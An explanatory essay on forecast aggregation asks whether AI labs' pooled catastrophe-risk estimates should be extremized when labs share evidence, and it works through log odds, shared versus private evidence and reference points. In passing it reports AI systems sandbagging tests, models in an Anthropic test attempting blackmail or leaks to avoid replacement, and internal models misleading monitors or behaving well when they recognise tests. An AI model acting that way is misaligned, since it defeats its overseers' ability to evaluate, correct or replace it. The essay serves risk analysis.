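# Should AI labs' pooled risk estimates be extremized when the labs share most of their evidence?

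## What does it mean to extremize the labs' pooled risk estimate?

Forecasters extremize an average of several probability estimates by moving it further from 50% in the direction it already leans, so that 70% might become 84% and 30% might become 16%. The usual reason is that the people who gave the estimates hold partly different evidence. Psychologists and statisticians developed much of the modern practice on questions about elections and other international events, which thousands of people can try to answer and whose outcomes are soon known.

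AI companies may soon have to combine probabilities too. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, wants the companies trying to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect) to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*, he also wants several companies to agree on a method and calculate the figure together, because a joint figure would put political pressure on all of them. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after a story that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes as apocryphal. In the story, the physicist Arthur Compton backed the first nuclear test in July 1945 because he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. In a 1959 interview, Compton gave a figure about ninety times smaller, slightly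 less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

A law could also bring such figures together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would make risk assessment compulsory. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. At present the labs judge these risks separately. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that the company makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

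Suppose three labs each state a probability that a specific irreversible step, such as training or releasing a given kind of system, leads to catastrophe. A regulator, or a joint body of the labs, has to combine the three probabilities into one. Whoever does this is the *pooler*, and the result is the *pooled estimate*. Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes a hypothetical meteorologist in much the same position. Three weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami directly at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor, who must decide whether to evacuate, wants a single figure.

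The labs' estimates can be pooled sensibly only if the labs are answering the same question, which is hard to arrange. One lab might estimate the chance that its own next model escapes control, while another estimates the chance that anyone's model does. We therefore assume that the labs have agreed on what the step is, what counts as a catastrophe, and the period in which it would have to happen.

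### Odds and log odds

Most pooling arithmetic is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 5% is 1 to 19, and 2% is 1 to 49.

Odds are convenient because updating them on new evidence takes only multiplication. Suppose that one in ten AI systems of some kind deliberately underperforms when tested. Before running any test, a tester should put the probability that a given system does this at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This starting probability is the *prior*. The tester has a detector that raises an alarm for 60% of the systems that deliberately underperform and 20% of those that do not. An alarm is therefore three times as likely if the system is deliberately underperforming, so when the alarm sounds the tester multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 9, which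 is a probability of 25%. Counting systems gives the same answer. Among 100 systems, the detector raises an alarm for 6 of the 10 that deliberately underperform and 18 of the 90 that do not, so 6 of the 24 alarms, or 25%, are correct.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, written in odds. If a second detector with the same error rates also sounds, the odds triple again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. This second step assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are independent, both among the systems that underperform on purpose and among those that do not. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the same condition for multiplying two forecasters' odds, and also require that both forecasters started from the same prior.

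Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The tester's prior of 10% has log odds of −2.20, and each alarm adds ln 3, or 1.10, so two alarms bring the total to zero, which is the log odds of 50%. Log odds are negative for probabilities below 50% and positive for those above. The scale is symmetrical, so 90% has log odds of +2.20, and it has no upper or lower limit. A move from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point, but it is larger on this scale than a move from 50% to 90% because it takes stronger evidence to justify.

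Suppose the three labs put the risk at 2%, 5% and 10%. Their log odds are −3.89, −2.94 and −2.20. The average is −3.01, which converts to a probability of 4.7%. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Neyman and Roughgarden interpret this procedure as averaging the evidence behind each forecast. A very low estimate has a large effect on the average. For example, Neyman and Roughgarden combine forecasts of 0.1% and 20% and get about 1.6%. Whether to average log odds or probabilities is a separate question, and it makes little difference for these three labs, since the mean of their probabilities is 5.7%.

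### The transformation

With a = 1 the labs' average stays where it is. To extremize it, the pooler puts it through a formula with an adjustable number a, the *extremizing factor*:

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1−p)^a)

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) write that this formula apparently comes from Karmarkar (1978). It was first used to describe how people weigh probabilities when they make risky choices. Baron and colleagues used it to correct the averages of forecasts they had collected from about 2,000 people on international events. They were surprised to find that values of *a* greater than 1 brought the averaged forecasts closer to what happened. In later work they also found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably, they thought, because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

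The formula looks more complicated than it is. Both t and 1−t have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides the first by the second:

t/(1−t) = p^a / (1−p)^a = (p/(1−p))^a

So the formula raises the odds to the power a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(t/(1−t)) = a × ln(p/(1−p))

and the whole operation comes down to multiplying the log odds by a. For the three labs, a factor of 2.5 turns −3.01 into −7.53. In odds, 1 to 20.3 becomes 1 to 1,859. The pooled estimate falls from 4.7% to about 0.05%.

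| Extremizing factor a | Log odds of the pooled estimate | Pooled estimate | About one chance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.51 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 1 (no change) | −3.01 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 1.5 | −4.52 | 1.1% | 93 |
| 2 | −6.02 | 0.24% | 414 |
| 2.5 | −7.53 | 0.05% | 1,860 |
| 3 | −9.03 | 0.01% | 8,380 |

A factor below 1, as in the first row, moves the estimate towards 50%, which is called *anti-extremizing*. A factor of 3, as in the last row, adds up the three labs' log odds, because three times the average of three numbers is their sum. This is the same as multiplying their odds together, and it would be right if every lab had started from a prior of 50% and then drawn on evidence entirely separate from the others'. Tammet and colleagues derive the version for two forecasters, where the factor is 2.

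Baron and colleagues used an extremizing factor of 2.5 to draw their illustrative curve. That is a realistic size, since a factor of 2.43 worked best for the mean forecasts of participants who rated themselves experts, but those forecasts were about world events, not AI risk.

Extremizing a risk estimate below 50% makes the risk look smaller. Under the formal definition in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), to extremize a probability below one half is to move it closer to zero, and the formula above does this for any subject and any a greater than 1. (A pooler can measure distance from a point other than 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends this for a place where rain falls on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, so the forecast there should go up.) Asking the labs for the probability that all goes well gives the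 same result, because the formula treats an event and its opposite alike. An average of 95.3% for safety becomes 99.95%, leaving the same 0.05% risk.

The extremized estimate is also lower than any single lab's. The most optimistic of the three labs put the risk at 2%, and extremizing by a factor of 2.5 makes the pooled estimate about 37 times smaller than that. A factor of only about 1.3 is enough to push it below 2%. This is not contradictory, since three people who each have a separate reason to think a step is safe may together have grounds for more confidence than any of them has alone. But a regulator who heard 0.05% after the labs had said 2%, 5% and 10% could reasonably ask where the extra confidence came from.

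The difference could easily change what the regulator does. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that a 0.1% chance of an imminent major hurricane may not be worth preparing for, that 1% could justify significant preparations and that 10% could mean compulsory evacuation. On a similar scale, the labs' plain average would justify serious precautions and the extremized average would justify none. If a law blocked any step with a risk above 1%, it would block the three labs' step at an extremizing factor of 1.5 but allow it at 1.6.

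### Shared and private evidence

Some of the labs' evidence is *shared evidence*, meaning that all the labs have used it in reaching their estimates. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several developers. The researchers placed the models in fictional companies with access to emails and sensitive information, and some models attempted blackmail or leaked information when doing so could keep them from being replaced, according to Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’*. Safety staff at every lab can read those results. If all three labs raised their estimates because of them, the same experiment has gone into the pooled estimate three times.

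*Private evidence* is evidence that only one lab has used. An obvious example is what a lab's staff see in a model that the company has not released. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources described advanced internal models that showed signs of hiding their reasoning or of satisfying human monitors with misleading explanations. Outsiders now know of this claim, but not how often the behaviour occurs or how strong the signs are. A lab that has the transcripts can base its estimate on details that its rivals lack.

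Private evidence can become shared. OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) had progressed over time, "despite its competitive sensitivity", and those figures become shared evidence once the other labs have taken them into account. Some findings are known to two labs but not the third, so they fit neither definition. The *overlap* between two labs, meaning the proportion of one lab's evidence that the other has also used, includes these findings.

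The right pooled estimate depends on what evidence the labs used, which the pooler can't tell from the three numbers alone. A lab could reach 5% from the published literature or from its own secret tests. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) endorses some sort of plain average when the forecasters' evidence is identical or heavily overlapping, and recommends extremizing when it is not. Rival AI labs read the same papers and run similar evaluations, but each also watches its own unreleased models, so it is unclear whether the pooler should tell the regulator 4.7%, 0.05%, or something else.

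## Why would an average of sound forecasts be too cautious?

Suppose a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and asks two forecasters how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each forecaster sees one flip, which comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin as from the fair one, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

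*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses this example to show that the right pooled estimate depends on what the forecasters saw. If they watched the same flip, only one head has come up and the right estimate is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, two heads have come up, so the odds double twice to 4 to 1 and the right estimate is 4/5. The average is 2/3 in both cases, so with different flips it is too low, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Extremizing it by a factor of 2 then gives exactly 4/5.

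Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* describes a patient whose MRI scan and blood test both show nothing wrong. One doctor sees only the scan, another sees only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Anyone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident, but any average of the two forecasts, such as the mean or median, is still 90%.

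### When all the evidence is private

We can calculate how much more confident the pooler should be. Suppose that k labs start from the same prior, with log odds L₀, and that each lab then studies evidence no other lab has. Let e₁ be the amount by which the first lab's evidence moves its log odds, e₂ the amount for the second lab, and so on. The first lab reports L₀ + e₁ and the second reports L₀ + e₂. Someone with all the evidence would start from the prior once and then add everything:

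full-information answer = L₀ + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)

The average of the labs' log odds is

average = L₀ + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k

An average of k labs' forecasts includes all of the prior but only one k-th of the evidence, so the full-information answer lies k times as far from the prior as the average does, in the same direction. *Tell Me Why* (2025) gives the same result for any number of experts, and *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) derives the two-expert version from Bayes' rule. To get this answer, the pooler multiplies the labs' odds together and divides by the prior odds k − 1 times, because every lab has already included the prior and it should count only once.

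For the two doctors, k is 2. If half of such patients are healthy, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the doctors' odds of 9 to 1 combine to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If 80% of such patients are healthy, the prior odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 81 to 4, or 95.3%.

Adding up the evidence like this is valid only if it is *conditionally independent*, as the two detectors' alarms had to be. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) uses the term for experts whose signals are independent once the true state of the world is fixed. The coin flips meet this condition because someone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the next flip from the last one. For someone who doesn't know, one head raises the chance of a head on the next flip from 3/4 to 5/6. So forecasters with entirely separate evidence will still tend to agree, and their agreement alone doesn't show that they share evidence.

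Labs can run separate experiments without their evidence being conditionally independent. Suppose dangerous models tend to behave well whenever they recognise a test. Two labs could then run different tests on different models and both get reassuring results because the models recognised the tests, so the second result would add little to the first. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* discusses the work of Hong and Page (2009), who showed that conditional independence is an unrealistic assumption when forecasters differ because they interpret the world differently.

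### Away from the prior, not away from 50%

The answer for the three labs depends heavily on the prior. The next table assumes that all three started from the same prior, used completely separate evidence, and reached estimates of 2%, 5% and 10%.

| Prior | Full-information answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 0.96% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 1% | 54% |

The usual formula measures distance from 50%, so with a factor of 3 it gives the top row. But labs that start from 50% believe, before seeing any evidence, that the step is as likely as not to end in catastrophe. If the labs started from 1%, they have all seen evidence that made them more worried. If each has seen different evidence of this kind, the regulator should be much more worried than any one lab, and the full-information answer is 54%. For an event that seemed unlikely from the start, the argument for extremizing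 can therefore favour raising the estimate. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends measuring the move from the base rate (how often such events happen), but an unprecedented catastrophe has no base rate, so the labs would have to agree on a prior by judgement.

A pooler who doesn't know the prior can guess it. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* proposes using the average of the forecasts as the guess, then applying Bayes' rule. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) report in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that, with two forecasters and conditionally independent evidence, this method's average squared error is at most 0.026 worse than that of someone who knows everything. No rule can guarantee a gap below about 0.0225. An extra squared error of 0.026 corresponds to a typical distance of 16 percentage points from the best estimate, which might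 be tolerable in a rain forecast but is larger than any of the three labs' estimates.

### Random error and holding back

At first, Baron and colleagues thought random error explained why extremizing worked. Near the ends of the probability scale, errors have more room on one side than on the other. Suppose the best possible estimate of a risk is 1%. One lab gets it right, a second overstates the odds by a factor of 4, and a third understates them by a factor of 4, so their estimates are 1%, 3.9% and 0.25%. The mean is 1.7%, which is too close to 50%, because the high estimate is off by nearly 3 percentage points and the low one can't be off by more than 1.

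The median in this example is 1%, which is correct. If forecasters are equally likely to err on either side of the best estimate, the median should be close to it, even if the errors on one side are much larger. Random error therefore gives no reason to extremize a median, at least with a large group. Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved medians too.

Baron and colleagues concluded that forecasters also hold back because they know they lack information. A forecaster might have two pieces of evidence that both point strongly towards an event, but give a more moderate probability because the rest of the evidence could point the other way. Baron and colleagues don't regard this as a bias, and it may well make the forecaster more accurate. But if everyone holds back, the median forecaster does too, so taking the median doesn't help.

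In their model, a forecaster starts from a prior centred on log odds of zero, or 50%, and then sees evidence that suggests log odds of x. The forecaster treats x as a noisy estimate of the log odds that full information would support. Bayes' rule shrinks this estimate to cx, where c is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. Extremizing multiplies cx by a factor a, which recovers x when a = 1/c. If c is 0.5, for example, evidence that suggests 1% leads the forecaster to report 9.1%, and extremizing by a factor of 2 returns the report to 1%. If forecasters know that they have all the available information, c is 1 and the pooler should not extremize.

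Baron and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They took 100 best estimates between 50% and 99.5%, added random error, multiplied the log odds by c, and searched for the extremizing factor that best recovered the original estimates. For the median, the best factor was exactly 1/c. The mean needed a larger factor because of the random error, and the formula then recovered the estimates to within half a percentage point. That error is small enough for elections, but it is ten times the 0.05% risk that a factor of 2.5 gives for the three labs. The simulation also didn't cover risks below 0.5%, because a 99.5% chance of one outcome is a 0.5% chance of the opposite.

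The labs' pooled estimate of 4.7% is an average of log odds, which Baron and colleagues suggest arguably removes the effect of random error, as the median does. The remaining reason to extremize it is the labs' caution, and whether that reason applies depends on what evidence they think they are missing. A lab might say 5% instead of 1% because its rivals may have seen something it hasn't. Pooling then brings in the missing evidence, so it makes sense to undo the lab's caution. But the lab might say 5% because nobody has ever built such a system and the evidence it would like doesn't exist. Pooling can't supply that evidence, so the caution should stay. Baron and colleagues call this irreducible uncertainty and expect questions with more of it to need less extremizing.

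Their model also assumes a large group whose forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. Three labs are a small group, and companies with similar commercial interests could all err in the same direction.

### Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average is underconfident, meaning too close to the overall frequency of the event.

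To see how this happens, suppose the two forecasters play the game with 80 coins, 40 of each kind, and always watch separate flips. A forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and gives a probability of 0. The table shows the results if the fair coins land heads exactly as often as expected.

| Flips | Coins | Two-headed coins | Average forecast | Proportion two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
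| Two heads | 50 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 20 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster is calibrated, because each gives 60 coins a 2/3 chance of being two-headed and 40 of those are. But when the average is 67%, the right figure is 80%, and when the average is 33%, the right figure is 0%. Both times the average is too close to 50%, the proportion of two-headed coins overall.

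*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* explains the theorem in terms of how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster with no information about individual coins would say 50% every time, and one with perfect information would always say 0% or 100%. More information therefore makes calibrated forecasts vary more. Averaging reduces the variation because one forecaster's high figures partly cancel the other's low ones. In the coin game, the standard deviation is 29 percentage points for each forecaster's probabilities and 39 for those of someone who sees both flips. For the average it is only 24, as if the forecast came from someone who knew less than either forecaster.

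Averaging log odds instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the result still falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. Satopää proves that no rule that always does this can make full use of calibrated forecasts, unless the forecasters' possible information is infinite in a way that he thinks the physical universe rules out.

But this result is about a rule that a pooler applies repeatedly, and it doesn't prove that the right answer for these three labs lies outside the range from 2% to 10%. With a prior of 5% and entirely separate evidence, the right answer is 4.1%. If the lab that said 10% had all of the other two labs' evidence and more, the right answer would be 10%.

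The theorem also doesn't determine how far to move an average. In the coin game, 67% should become 80%, which takes an extremizing factor of 2, but 33% should become 0%, which no finite factor can achieve. Ranjan and Gneiting fit a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes to decide how far to move the average. A regulator has no such record for catastrophes that have never happened.

In a single case, extremizing can move the estimate the wrong way. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives an example with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns whether the situation is one of A and B, and the other learns whether it is one of A and C. Suppose the forecasters are labs, the overall risk is 15%, and each lab reports 5% if the answer is yes and 25% if it is no. When both report 5%, the situation must be A. The labs would report the same figures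 if the risk were zero in A, 10% in B and C, and 40% in D, or if it were 10% in A, zero in B and C, and 50% in D. Moving their average of 5% further from the overall 15% is right if the risk in A is zero and wrong if it is 10%. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that the same calibrated forecasts may fit many different right answers.

The theorem assumes that the labs are calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes work by Hora (2004) showing that averaging can improve calibration when individual forecasters are overconfident. If each lab is too sure of its own estimate, a plain average may already be about right, and extremizing it would make it overconfident.

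## How does shared evidence get counted more than once?

The calculation for separate evidence assumed that the labs had nothing in common except their prior. Real labs have also read the same papers. Let s be the amount by which this shared evidence moves the log odds, and let e₁, e₂ and so on stand for each lab's private evidence, as before. The first lab now reports L₀ + s + e₁ and the second reports L₀ + s + e₂. Someone with all the evidence would start from the prior, add the shared evidence once, and then add every lab's private evidence:

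full-information answer = L₀ + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)

The prior and the shared evidence together give the public estimate, so its log odds are P = L₀ + s. Every lab's report contains the whole of P, so the average does too, but the average contains only one k-th of the private evidence:

average = P + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k

The full-information answer therefore lies k times as far from the public estimate as the average does:

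full-information answer = P + k × (average − P)

A pooler who extremizes by the factor k should measure from the public estimate. This is the same as measuring from the prior only if the shared evidence has no net effect, and from 50% only if the public estimate is 50%. In odds, the pooler multiplies the labs' odds together and divides by the public odds k − 1 times. The rule works only if the evidence is conditionally independent and the pooler knows the public estimate. A pooler who doesn't know it has to use a smaller factor that depends on how much the labs' evidence overlaps.

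Suppose two forecasters watch one flip together in the basket of coins example, each then watches another flip alone, and all three come up heads. Each forecaster has seen two heads and gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. All three heads together justify odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. A pooler who measures from 50% multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, because this counts the shared flip twice. A pooler who knows about the shared flip divides once by its odds of 2 to 1 and gets 8 to 1.

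### Four reference points for the three labs

The next table applies a factor of 3 to the labs' average of 4.7%, measuring from four different points.

| Reference point | Pooled estimate | What the pooler counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.012% | The prior and the shared papers |
| 1%, the labs' prior | 54% | The shared papers |
| 4%, a possible public estimate | 6.4% | Nothing |
| 8%, another possible public estimate | 1.6% | Nothing |

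Suppose the labs' prior was 1% and the published research alone justifies 4%. The research has then raised the odds from 1:99 to 1:24, a factor of about 4.1. Any difference between a lab's estimate and 4% comes from its private evidence. That evidence roughly halves the odds for the lab that estimates 2%, raises them by about a quarter for the lab that estimates 5%, and multiplies them by about 2.7 for the lab that estimates 10%. Together, the three labs' private evidence raises the odds by a factor of 1.65, from 1:24 to about 1:14.5, which gives a pooled estimate of 6.4%.

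A pooler who measures from the 1% prior applies the papers' factor of 4.1 three times, so the papers alone multiply the odds by 70. As a result, three labs that all think catastrophe is unlikely produce a pooled estimate of 54%. A pooler who measures from 50% instead counts the public odds of 1 to 24 three times, because each lab's odds contain them and the pooler multiplies all three together. This makes the pooled odds 576 times too low and accounts for nearly all of the extra confidence in the 0.012% estimate.

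If the published research justifies 8%, the same three reports imply different private evidence. The lab that estimates 2% must have private evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of more than 4, and the lab that estimates 5% must also have seen something reassuring. Only the lab that estimates 10% has private evidence that points to a higher risk. The private evidence is now reassuring on balance, and the pooled estimate falls to 1.6%, below all three labs' estimates.

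The pooled estimate moves up from the labs' average of 4.7% if the public estimate is below that average, and down if it is above. The size of the move is also very sensitive to the public estimate. Because the pooler divides by the public odds twice, doubling those odds cuts the pooled odds to a quarter. With ten labs the pooler would divide nine times, and doubling the public odds would cut the pooled odds by a factor of 512. A regulator that invites more labs to take part therefore makes its answer depend more heavily on the public estimate, which none of the labs supplied.

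A pooler who uses the correct public estimate can still count some findings twice. Suppose the labs that say 5% and 10% have both seen the same confidential test result, which doubled each lab's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, and the third lab has not. The public estimate excludes the result because one lab doesn't know it, so the formula treats it as two separate pieces of private evidence. The formula gives 6.4%, but the correct answer would be 3.3%.

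### Double-counting in an experiment

Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, measured the effect of this mistake. They secretly picked one of ten letters and filled an urn with three balls for that letter and one for each of the other nine. Students at Stanford saw a few draws from the urn and gave a probability for each letter. The researchers corrected each student's probabilities for attitude to risk and multiplied them together. They then compared the result with the forecast of someone who had seen every draw, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. I will give this distance as a percentage of the distance for someone who had seen no draws and gave every letter 10%.

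When every draw was private, the pooled forecasts had 14% to 28% of the error of a forecast made with no information. When everyone saw some of the same draws, that figure rose to 157%, 205% and 152% in three experiments. In one round, the shared draw showed the letter H, which was wrong, and the pooled forecast peaked at H. A ball for H makes H three times as likely relative to any other letter. If a pooler simply multiplies the odds of the eleven students in that experiment, the one ball is counted eleven times, as a factor of 3 to the power of 11, or about 177,000.

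Chen and colleagues then divided out the shared draws, using a ten-letter version of the two-state formula above. The distances in the same three experiments fell to between 18% and 22%, about as low as when all the evidence was private. Uncorrected pooling did less damage in two other experiments, where only half of the students saw the shared draw or where two different shared draws were used. The distances there were 60% and 58% without the correction, and 44% and 31% with it.

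This is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold. The researchers could apply it only because they had run the draws themselves and knew exactly how much evidence each ball provided. A regulator can find out which papers the labs have read, but not what the papers imply about the risk.

### Does averaging count shared evidence twice?

Some writers on forecasting say that taking a plain average leads to the same mistake. Satopää attributes this view to Kim and colleagues (2001) and to Palley and Soll (2015), and he tests it with an example. Three interns make independent forecasts of some quantity whose expected value is zero. Each of two experts hears a different intern privately, and both hear the third. The experts then make their own forecasts.

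Suppose the intern both experts hear forecasts 4, and the interns they hear separately forecast 2 and 1. Under Satopää's assumptions, the right forecast is the sum of the forecasts one has heard, so the experts forecast 6 and 5, and someone who heard all three interns would forecast 7. The experts' average is 5.5, which is the shared 4 plus half of 2 and half of 1. This average weights the shared forecast correctly, but it is too low because it gives each private forecast only half the weight it should.

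The labs' average has the same fault. If the public estimate is 4%, the private evidence should multiply the odds by 1.65, but the average includes only a third of that evidence in log odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.18. The average is therefore 4.7% when it should be 6.4%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) seem to contradict this in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, an earlier version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. They write that with two experts the average double-counts the prior. In one of their models, the experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Suppose the prior is worth as much as two past loans, and each expert has studied two further loans that the other hasn't seen. Each expert then gives equal weight to the prior and their own evidence, so the average of their forecasts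 gives half the weight to the prior and a quarter to each expert's evidence. A forecaster with all the evidence would give each of the three a third, so the average does give the prior too much weight.

Each account is right on its own scale. Someone estimating a default rate takes a weighted average, and the weights must add up to one, so if private evidence gets too little weight, the prior must get too much. Log odds add, so the weights need not sum to one, and an average can give private evidence too little weight while weighting the prior and the shared evidence correctly. In both cases, the remedy is to move the average away from what everyone already knew.

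An average therefore does well when everyone has seen nearly the same thing. Satopää's example is the 1906 country fair in Plymouth, where 787 people looked at an ox and guessed its weight. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound off the correct answer.

Averaging the labs' estimates gives their private evidence too little weight, while extremizing from the wrong point gives shared evidence too much. In log odds, the average is off by two-thirds of the labs' combined private evidence, and extremizing by a factor of 3 from 50% is off by twice the log odds of the public estimate. For a rare event, the second error is likely to be much larger. With a public estimate of 4%, the average is about a quarter too low, and extremizing from 50% gives a risk more than 500 times too low. With a public estimate of 8%, the average is three times too high, but extremizing from 50% is still about 130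 times too low. A regulator that doesn't know the public estimate would do far less harm by using the plain average than by using the usual formula, which extremizes from 50%.

Satopää considers a pooler who can't tell the shared forecast from the private ones. If all three interns are equally informative, the pooler using his formula adds two-thirds of each expert's forecast. This gives the shared intern a weight of 4/3, which is too much, and each private intern a weight of 2/3, which is too little. The pooler deliberately overweights the shared evidence because this is the only way to give the private evidence more weight. A pooler who has heard the shared intern directly doesn't need to make this compromise.

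### Extremizing away from a base rate

Lichtendahl and colleagues propose a definition that avoids the worst of these errors. A pooled forecast extremizes the average if it is further than the average, in the same direction, from the forecast based on prior information alone. Otherwise it anti-extremizes. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%. If extremizing meant moving away from 50%, the 40% forecast would count as less extreme.

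Suppose the base rate of rain in Phoenix is 10%, and two forecasters who have seen separate signs of rain each say 30%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 from 50% lowers the forecast to 16%, even though both forecasters expected more rain than usual. Extremizing from the base rate instead raises it to 62%. But if both forecasters saw the same satellite picture, which alone justifies 25%, and the rest of their evidence was separate, the right answer is 36%. Extremizing from the base rate moves the forecast in the right direction in this example, but it still counts the picture twice.

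Lichtendahl and colleagues use "shared information" for what all the experts know and the pooler does not. If the pooler has also seen the satellite picture, it belongs with the prior, as does anything else the pooler knows. A regulator whose staff have read the same papers as the labs can therefore treat the public estimate as its prior and extremize from there, and the definition then agrees with the formula above.

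A pooler with a long record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't have to choose a reference point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) writes extremizing as μ₀ + α(μ − μ₀), where μ is the mean forecast, μ₀ is a reference value such as the forecasters' common prior, and α is the extremizing factor. This equals αμ plus a constant, (1 − α)μ₀, so the pooler can estimate α and the constant by ordinary regression on the record and calculate the reference value from them. Lichtendahl and colleagues had such records, including one of more than a million home loans, 8.5% of which ended in default, and one of used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes per irreversible step, so the regulator has to choose a reference point.

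### What could serve as the public estimate?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The obvious substitute for a base rate is a panel of people outside the labs, who are assumed to have seen little beyond the published evidence.

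Two recent panels are candidates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and considered two scenarios. In one, AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

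The other panel is a survey by AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis included 1,580 researchers. The main question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

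The next table shows what the three labs' estimates become if the regulator adopts each of these figures as the public estimate and uses a factor of 3.

| Source | Event | Panel's figure | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 54% |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 4.1% |
| Same experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 0.96% |
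| Same experts, slow progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 22% |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio, median | Extinction or similar, no date given | 10% | 0.96% |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio, mean | Extinction or similar, no date given | 18.3% | 0.24% |

Some of this spread would disappear once the regulator specified exactly what it was asking. The panel's figure must cover the same agreed period as the labs' estimates. A lab deciding whether to build superintelligence is presumably not in the world of slow progress, which rules out the 2%. Specifying the question would not settle whether to use a median or a mean, and in the AI Impacts survey that choice changes the result by a factor of four.

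The panels were also asked about all AI, while the labs are judging one step. If half of the experts' 5% for 2050 came from the step in question, the public estimate for that step would be about 2.5%, and the labs' pooled estimate would rise from 4.1% to 15%. It would rise because the labs' reports are fixed, so a lower public estimate means their private evidence must point more strongly towards danger. But the regulator can't assume that the risk from one step is always lower than the panel's figure for all AI, because the panel's forecast allows for the possibility that nobody ever takes a dangerous step, while the labs' estimates assume that someone does.

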